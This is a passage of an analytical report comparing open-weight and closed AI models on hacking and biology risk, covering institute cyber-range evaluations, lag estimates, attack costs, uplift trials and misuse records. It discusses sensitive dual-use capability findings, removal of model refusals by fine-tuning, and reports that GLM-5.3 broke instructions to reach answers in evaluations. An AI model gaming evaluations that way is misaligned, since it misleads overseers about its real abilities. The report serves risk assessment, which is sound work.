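Each short task requires a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with those of older models. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

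The long test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (4 months) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (just under 7 months) |
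| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (5 months) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (at least 7 months) |

AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That describes GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek's lag on the range was probably longer than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not the best closed model for hacking at the time.

AISI regards the range as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, but AISI could not tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going. The cause matters for forecasting because better general training might fix poor planning without any new security data.

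AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the two ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on only two models. AISI also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

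AISI also warned that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to elicit their best performance. Someone who spent weeks adapting one model to one purpose would presumably find a shorter lag. A higher token limit did not shorten the lag, as the open-weight models still matched the same closed models when AISI ran all 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens each.

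### Kimi K3 and the last stage of an exploit

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University containing 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working exploit.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The gap was widest at the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The US models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. This difference is too large to be due to chance. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar flaws, zero successes would be compatible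 with a true success rate of up to about 9%, far below the US models' 49%.

The published scores alone are not enough to express that gap in months. Estimating the lag requires a closed model with a known release date and a score close to Kimi K3's, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the institutes did not name the US models.

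On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 soon followed with 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind if the threshold is a single completed attack, but it had not caught up if the threshold is arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench.

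The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's score on CAISI's combined scale of hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

The Decoder suggests that one reason Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on hacking is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling a closed Anthropic model, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, the training data would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. This explanation is plausible but untested, and even if it is right, distillation limited open models' hacking ability only briefly. In August, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, and by October Kimi K3.1 Pro was strong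 at exploits even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training.

### Three successes against two

AISI's next comparison, which appeared in December 2026, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. It used three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Both models had the same agent software and hacking tools, with up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as released, and Kimi never refused. The results below come from *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) and *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

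| Range | Situation | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Attacker starts inside a small network with antivirus and other basic protections | 3 of 10 (average: step 20 of 23) | 2 of 10 (average: step 19 of 23) |
| Doing Life Advanced | Attacker starts outside, with no passwords, and the machines have current patches | 1 of 10 | None (best run: step 21 of 23) |
| Zero Energy | Tighter security and no deliberately planted way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

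AISI described the two models as comparable. Ten attempts reveal little about a success rate, so it is worth working out what that word can mean here. If a model succeeds $x$ times in $n$ independent attempts, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

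The 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 65% for Kimi's 3 of 10 and about 3 to 56% for Mythos 5's 2 of 10. If the true rate were at the lower end of an interval, a result at least as high as the observed one would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the same holds at the upper end for a result at least as low.

The difference between the two rates is just as uncertain. Newcombe's method, a standard approximation, gives a range from 26 percentage points in favour of Mythos 5 to 44 points in favour of Kimi. Even if Mythos 5's true success rate were 50% and Kimi's were 20%, Kimi would do at least as well as Mythos 5 in about 11% of comparisons with ten runs per model.

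"Comparable" can therefore mean that AISI saw no sign of a large difference, but not that the models are equally good. The average number of steps, which also uses information from failed runs, supports AISI's reading, as do the results on the other two ranges. But these three pieces of evidence are not fully independent, because the Advanced range is a harder version of Doing Life. A test that both models always fail also gives little evidence about which is better. Faisal reports that AISI said it could not rule out modest differences.

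AISI would need roughly 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 20%. Kimi's successful runs reportedly cost $42 each, so 290 runs would cost about $12,000, or more if failed runs cost more. This seems affordable for a government institute, although the runs would also take time and Mythos 5 may cost more.

Small samples are enough when the difference is extreme. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The exact interval for 12 of 12 starts at 74%, while the interval for Kimi's 0 of 12 ends at 26%, so luck is not a reasonable explanation for the gap. However, a set-up error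 gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and its success rate without that help is less certain.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that its earlier estimate of 4 to 7 months had broadly held. But lag is measured from when closed models first reached a given level, which may have been before Mythos 5 came out in June. Epoch AI, a research group, describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, and a difference that small would be hard to detect in ten runs. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on these ranges, the lag is closer to six months.

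The ability of open-weight models matters more than the small change in their lag behind closed models. They are still several months behind, but they can now attack a small company's network from start to finish. However, neither Doing Life range had defenders or penalised models for setting off alarms, and both contained a planted route for the attacker. AISI cites a judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027.

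### The price of a successful attack

Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* describes the $42 figure as an average over successful runs. It therefore leaves out the money spent on failures. If a success costs $c_s$, a failure costs $c_f$ and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of getting one success is

$$c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f.$$

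With $p = 0.3$ and failures that also cost $42, the expected cost per success is $140. The 95% interval for the success rate corresponds to costs between about $64 and $630. Failures may well cost more than successes, since a stuck model can keep using tokens until it reaches the limit. Even several hundred dollars is little compared with the cost of 20 or more hours of an expert's time, so including failures does not change the practical conclusion much.

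Martin notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. In AISI's July study, a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised rates. To avoid counting failed attempts, AISI also compared short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different prices.

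An attacker could run V4-Pro on the range about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro can sometimes get past the point where it usually stalls.

Harder targets cost more to exploit. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the model worked autonomously and that Firefox has more than 200 million users. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious page before they received the fix, and the $1,000 does not cover that.

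### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI combines scores from several security tests into a single index. In the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model, at 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, had scored 162 and 165. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* states Epoch's conclusion in its title. A separate analysis, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and puts GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind.

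| Source | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three ranges | about 4.5 |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index of general ability | 2 to 3 |

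Much of the gap between Epoch's figure and AISI's arises because they count from different dates. AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release, while Epoch's 6 to 7 months make sense only if counted back from October, when it published the figure. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. On Epoch's scores, GPT-5.5 had passed 160 in April, so GLM-5.3 was about four months behind at release. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some scores in the index come from only a few tests.

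The type of task makes a larger difference. KIberblick reports Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities. That is slightly ahead of two closed models, Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), but GLM-5.3 was well behind both on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. Combining the two skills into a single "cyber" score obscures this difference, which matters because defenders benefit from finding flaws and attackers need to exploit them.

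Token limits can matter more than the lag itself. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures each model by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert work, at which it succeeds half of the time. When the evaluators gave GPT-5.3-Codex 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the increase was worth

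$$5.7 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

of ordinary progress. An evaluator who gave closed models generous limits and open ones tight limits could double or triple the apparent lag. Equal limits are the obvious remedy, but equal token limits are not equal budgets when one model's tokens cost a small fraction of another's. An attacker with a fixed amount of money could let the cheaper model work for longer.

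Almost all these tests use open-weight models as released. Further training to elicit their abilities might also shorten the lag, though it added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* warns that some outside providers run open-weight models badly, which makes the models look weaker and the lag longer. But it also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident.

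Evaluators also disagree about which closed models to count. Raschka includes only models available to the public. AISI and Epoch include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected users, and this can give an earlier date for when closed models first reached a capability. Estimates of how long a capability stays behind controls should include restricted models. They should also include models that developers have never released, but those models' scores are rarely known.

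A score can also reflect cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated instructions in some of its evaluations. A model that breaks the rules to find an answer may lack the skill the question was meant to test. In a simulated attack, it is less clear that cheating makes the score misleading, because a real attacker would not care which rules the model broke.

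These estimates suggest that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months during 2026, with wide variation between tasks. The estimates are too imprecise to support finer claims, such as that the gap changed by a month between July and December. Open models seem to catch up a little faster in general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its overall index since January 2026, compared with three months in its previous estimate.

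### Biology and chemistry

The evidence on biology and chemistry is far thinner. AISI has the kind of tests needed to estimate the lag. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, along with tests of writing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. People with relevant PhDs scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, and by 2025 the best models exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%. But the published charts for these subjects compare the best models with experts, not open-weight models with closed ones. The report's overall lag estimate of 4 to 8 months comes from outside data and is not specific to biology. AISI warns against extending its July findings on hacking to other abilities.

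General knowledge scores are a poor substitute for results on dangerous tasks. NIST published CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from 2025. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. An evaluator with only the MMLU-Pro scores would have concluded that the two models were almost equally capable. There could be a similar gap on dangerous biology tasks, or none, and MMLU-Pro scores are not enough to determine which.

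The gpt-oss study comes closest to measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four main biology tests, which implies a lag of nearly four months or more on those three. OpenAI, which developed both models, compared only one open-weight model from 2025 with one closed model.

To estimate properly how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators would have to run the same difficult tests on a series of closed models with known release dates, and on each leading open-weight model as it appears. Closed developers would have to switch off their safeguards for the evaluators, as they have for hacking tests. The tests would also have to be hard enough to distinguish newer models from older ones, because once several generations get nearly everything right, evaluators can't match an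 open-weight model's score to a particular release date.

The resulting number would still be weaker evidence of misuse risk than it is for hacking. On a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself, so a completed run comes close to the harmful act. When a model correctly answers a question about a laboratory procedure, a person still has to obtain the materials, do the work and notice when something has gone wrong.

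## Trials with people: does access change what novices can do?

Uplift trials test whether people can act on a model's answers, by comparing participants who have access to one with participants who do not.

### How an uplift trial works

Chance decides who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the model might already be more skilled or more determined, and that could explain any difference in results. The control group normally has ordinary internet access, since a misuser without the model would have that too. Both groups attempt the same task, and whoever scores the results does not know which group produced them. If a share $p_M$ of the model group succeeds and a share $p_C$ of the control group, the uplift is

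$$p_M - p_C \quad \text{or, as a ratio,} \quad \frac{p_M}{p_C}.$$

A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 60% to 70% are both 10 percentage points, but the first triples the number of people who succeed and the second increases it by a sixth.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts two definitions of "uplift". The broad one, from the research institute RAND, counts any improvement in human performance, while the narrower one, from the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Trials can measure uplift in the broad sense, but researchers have to infer it in the narrow sense because they cannot ethically ask volunteers to complete the harmful task.

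It is also hard to keep control groups from being exposed to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, points out that control participants may use AI tools at home, read AI-written text in search results, or hear about the task from people in the other group. Each of these makes the groups more alike, so trials tend to understate the uplift. Incentives also affect the results, since a volunteer paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone committed to a cause.

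### The first studies

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied an open-weight model directly in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Each participant put openly malicious questions to both Meta's safeguarded chat version of the largest Llama 2 model and a version that outside developers had fine-tuned, for about $200, to stop refusing.

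The safeguarded version refused almost every time, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained all the information needed in the one to three hours available, though one participant came very close. All but one participant said the altered version was much more helpful. Further fine-tuning on virology papers, which cost about $20, did not appreciably change the model's accuracy.

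Every participant used both versions, and no group had only the internet. The exercise therefore measured how much the safeguards withheld, not how much the model added to a search engine. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that a model makes it quicker to find and easier to understand. That claim is reasonable, but an internet-only group would have tested it.

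Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) added the missing control group in a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

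Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average and teams without one scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.64$). None of the twelve plans was good enough to support an effective attack. But a modest benefit from having a model is still possible, because there were so few teams. The published scores imply a 95% interval for the effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points.

A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different backgrounds to one of the scenarios. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team of experienced language-model users scored 5.24, the highest of all, although its plan skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, this team appeared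 to succeed because it read published research carefully, and hardly at all because of jailbreaks. One of the two models also refused so many questions that its users went back to search engines. The result therefore applies to safeguarded models and provides little evidence about models whose refusals have been removed.

The press release presented the finding as showing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state actors. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement because the study tested only planning.

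OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with access used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. Each person did five written tasks covering the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers out of 10. Access raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students.

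Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. When researchers run many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so the correction sets a stricter threshold for each. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that total accuracy, tested alone, would have been significant at the usual threshold. It also acknowledges that the usual threshold may be wrong for this purpose, because it is meant mainly to prevent false alarms, and a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

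The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that one person's performance over a few hours on an artificial task is a poor guide to what a group with plenty of time could do. He added that even a tiny effect might matter enormously in this field. Both objections are fair, but they are reasons to think the trial uninformative and do not show that GPT-4 was dangerous.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

These studies all scored what participants wrote. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

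A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. Participants worked on their own, without protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled them before testing so the assessors could not tell which group each sample came from.

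Together, the five tasks use harmless materials to model the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours the group with models. $P$ is the probability of a result at least that favourable if access made no difference.

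| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

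Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without models and four with them. The models' clearest benefit was in growing cells, where participants who had them succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at this task, against 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference ($P = 0.025$). Two problems weaken this evidence. Leaving out people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment, and the trial tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons.

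Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to pool all five tasks, and estimated that access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so another trial needs to confirm the result. When they broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI access was ahead at 21 of them. These results depend on each other, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Still, they are the best sign in the trial that AI models help novices get started and get further.

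Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without access became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

### What a null result can exclude

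Whether a trial can detect an effect depends on its power, the probability that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_C(1-p_C) + p_M(1-p_M)\big]}{(p_M - p_C)^2}.$$

The two $z$ values set how often the trial may raise a false alarm and how often it may miss a real effect. For the conventional two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 15%,

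$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.1275)}{0.10^2} \approx 140.$$

Smaller effects need far more people.

| Success without the model | Success with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 75 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

A trial with 75 people in each group has only about a 54% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%.

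The tasks proved much harder than Hong and colleagues had planned for. Pilot work led them to expect that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core sequence, and outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group finished it. The researchers calculate that, at that rate, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

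Once the data are in, the interval for the difference is more informative than the trial's power. For the core sequence, it runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. Saying that the trial "found no effect" leaves out that the 21-point jump the researchers had planned for is very unlikely and that a doubling of the success rate remains quite possible.

Doubling a small chance of success adds little risk if very few people would ever attempt the harm. If many would, or if the harm could be on the scale of a pandemic, the same doubling could matter more than anything else in the risk assessment.

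A trial meant as a warning system can also accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers, as OpenAI's remark about false alarms implies. Suppose the researchers test only for improvement and accept a 20% false alarm rate, so that one harmless model in five would trigger further testing. About 110 people per group would then give them a 95% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 15%. This design needs fewer people than the conventional one and would miss far fewer dangers.

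*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. Such descriptions help explain a result, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs some estimate of how large the effect is, and a handful of volunteers cannot provide one.

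### Why written tests show more uplift

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with models of the same generation. Biology novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. With access to models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

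The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without models 5%.

This study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models on a fixed schedule. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one task each under one condition. A few people found some of the published questions online in full. These flaws could shift the estimate, but they seem unlikely to explain an effect this large.

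Models of the same generation therefore roughly tripled novices' scores on written tests but made no clear difference to whether they completed laboratory work. One explanation is that a model can answer a written question by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices using them, so a novice could gain a lot by passing on the model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the answer, and some of the skills this requires, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a video than from text.

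Novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. When participants in the laboratory trial had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the correct ones. Such an error would lose marks only once on a written test, but it can make a physical procedure fail days later with no indication of the cause.

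Participants had to assemble the DNA to complete the core sequence of tasks, and fewer than one in five in either group managed it. Help with growing cells could therefore do little for the final result. The internet group also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, which gave it time to catch up on tasks where models mainly saved time.

One exception among the written tests was a long virology design problem, on which the control group scored 58% and the model group 53%. Participants had received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, this probably removed much of what a model could contribute. Measured uplift depends partly on how much researchers give the control group.

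Smaller company trials also test something between multiple-choice knowledge and laboratory work. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic asked novices to plan the acquisition of biological weapons with and without its models, and the uplift it saw contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Earlier such studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants, so one talented person could noticeably change the result.

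### Trials of hacking

Hacking is easier to study this way, because a participant can carry out the whole task on a simulated network without harming anyone. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial with 40 people who tested a network for security weaknesses. The researchers paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI assistant that ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The control group could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours on an identical network.

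With 20 people per group, a yes-or-no measure would detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in success from 20% to 60%. This trial collects more information because each person can report many weaknesses. The researchers compiled 128 distinct findings from the participants and from an AI agent working alone. Pairing also removes some of the variation between people. But the participants were not simply novices, and an expert's gain from a model may be larger or smaller than a beginner's.

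*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one researcher with no hacking experience who attempted competition challenges using an AI tool built on ChatGPT and Claude models, and compares the results with a survey of 29 competitors. A case study like this can show where a beginner gets stuck, but not how much the tool raises an average person's chance of success.

### Which models the trials tested

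| Trial | People | Model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 | Llama 2, refusals removed | Llama 2 with safeguards |
| Mouton and colleagues | 36 in the main teams | Two unnamed models with safeguards | Internet only |
| OpenAI | 100 | GPT-4, without refusals for experts | Internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several closed models from 2025 | Internet only |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Closed models from 2025, classifiers off | Internet only |
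| *Beyond Automation* | 40 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No language model |

Only the first of these trials gave people an open-weight model with its refusals deliberately removed, and that model dates from 2023. None compared such a model with a safeguarded closed one. The biology trials all used models from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, open or closed.

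The laboratory trial is still indirect evidence about open-weight models. A closed model with its classifiers off resembles an open-weight model of equal ability, apart from any refusals that remain from its training. If open-weight models are several months behind in biology, as they are in hacking, then by early 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable as what these novices used. This is uncertain because the lag in biology is poorly measured.

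In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. This is a loose measure because it comes from what participants happened to write about their experience. Some of them had also worked on testing language models before. If the figure is roughly right, though, an open-weight model's willingness to answer would have given these people little they could not already get from closed models.

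### A trial of marginal risk

Almost all of these trials measure uplift over an internet without AI, which was a realistic baseline in 2023. A trial measuring the marginal risk of a new open-weight model in late 2026 would have to give both groups the internet, older open-weight models and closed models, and give one group a maliciously fine-tuned version of the new model as well. Both groups would be free to combine tools and try to jailbreak the closed models. A third group with only the internet would provide a fixed baseline.

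The main practical obstacle is that a new release usually adds little to the one before it. If 10% of novices succeed with existing tools and 13% with the new model, a trial would need about 1,770 people per group to detect the difference with 80% power. If each person spent 156 hours in a laboratory, the maximum in the 2025 trial, the two groups would need about 550,000 hours in total. Counting completed steps would reduce the number of people needed, because it also captures the progress of those who fail. But researchers would then have to judge how much each extra step adds to the chance of harm.

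Another problem is that these trials are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 came out partway through, and the researchers added it for the model group. A trial can inform a release decision only if it finishes before the release, and the baseline it measures against may change every few weeks.

Ethical concerns also limit the size of a trial. OpenAI kept its sample small partly because every participant learns something about creating biological threats, and repeating the trial would teach more people. It ran criminal background checks, required confidentiality agreements, and based each task on a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete process. A trial of marginal risk would expose more people to such information than OpenAI's did, and would give some of them a model trained to cause harm, on machines the researchers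 would have to secure. The participants would still be law-abiding volunteers, whose skills and motives differ from those of the people they are meant to represent.

Harmless substitute tasks, like those in the laboratory trial, avoid much of this danger, but it is uncertain how well they represent the real tasks. Hacking trials face the fewest of these obstacles and need no laboratory. Researchers could extend the design of *Beyond Automation* by recruiting several hundred novices and giving the control group older open-weight models and safeguarded closed ones.

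## What is known about real use and misuse

Trials with volunteers can't provide evidence about intent, so it has to come from how people use released models in the real world. Nobody keeps a central log of that use, so researchers have to reconstruct it from whatever traces people leave.

### Partial records

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can count how often people download a model, but it can't track what they do with it afterwards. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, reports that 7% of downloads went to models that people had modified at least twice.

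Researchers therefore work with partial records, each with its own bias.

| Record | What it captures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Models on offer and their downloads | Misses private copies and counts repackaged ones several times |
| Scans for exposed servers | Models installed on machines that anyone can reach | Covers only badly secured machines |
| Criminal forums | Tools that people sell or recommend | Sellers exaggerate, and skilled groups keep quiet |
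| Police and hotline reports | Illegal material and identified victims | Depends on what people report and where investigators look |
| Developers' threat reports | Abuse of the developer's own service | Misses copies running on other people's machines |

*OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed model servers, describes a command that lists every model installed in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Researchers can scan servers left open to the internet by sending them this command. The list shows which models are installed, but not what anyone asked them. It may not show who uses them either, since outsiders can take over an unprotected server.

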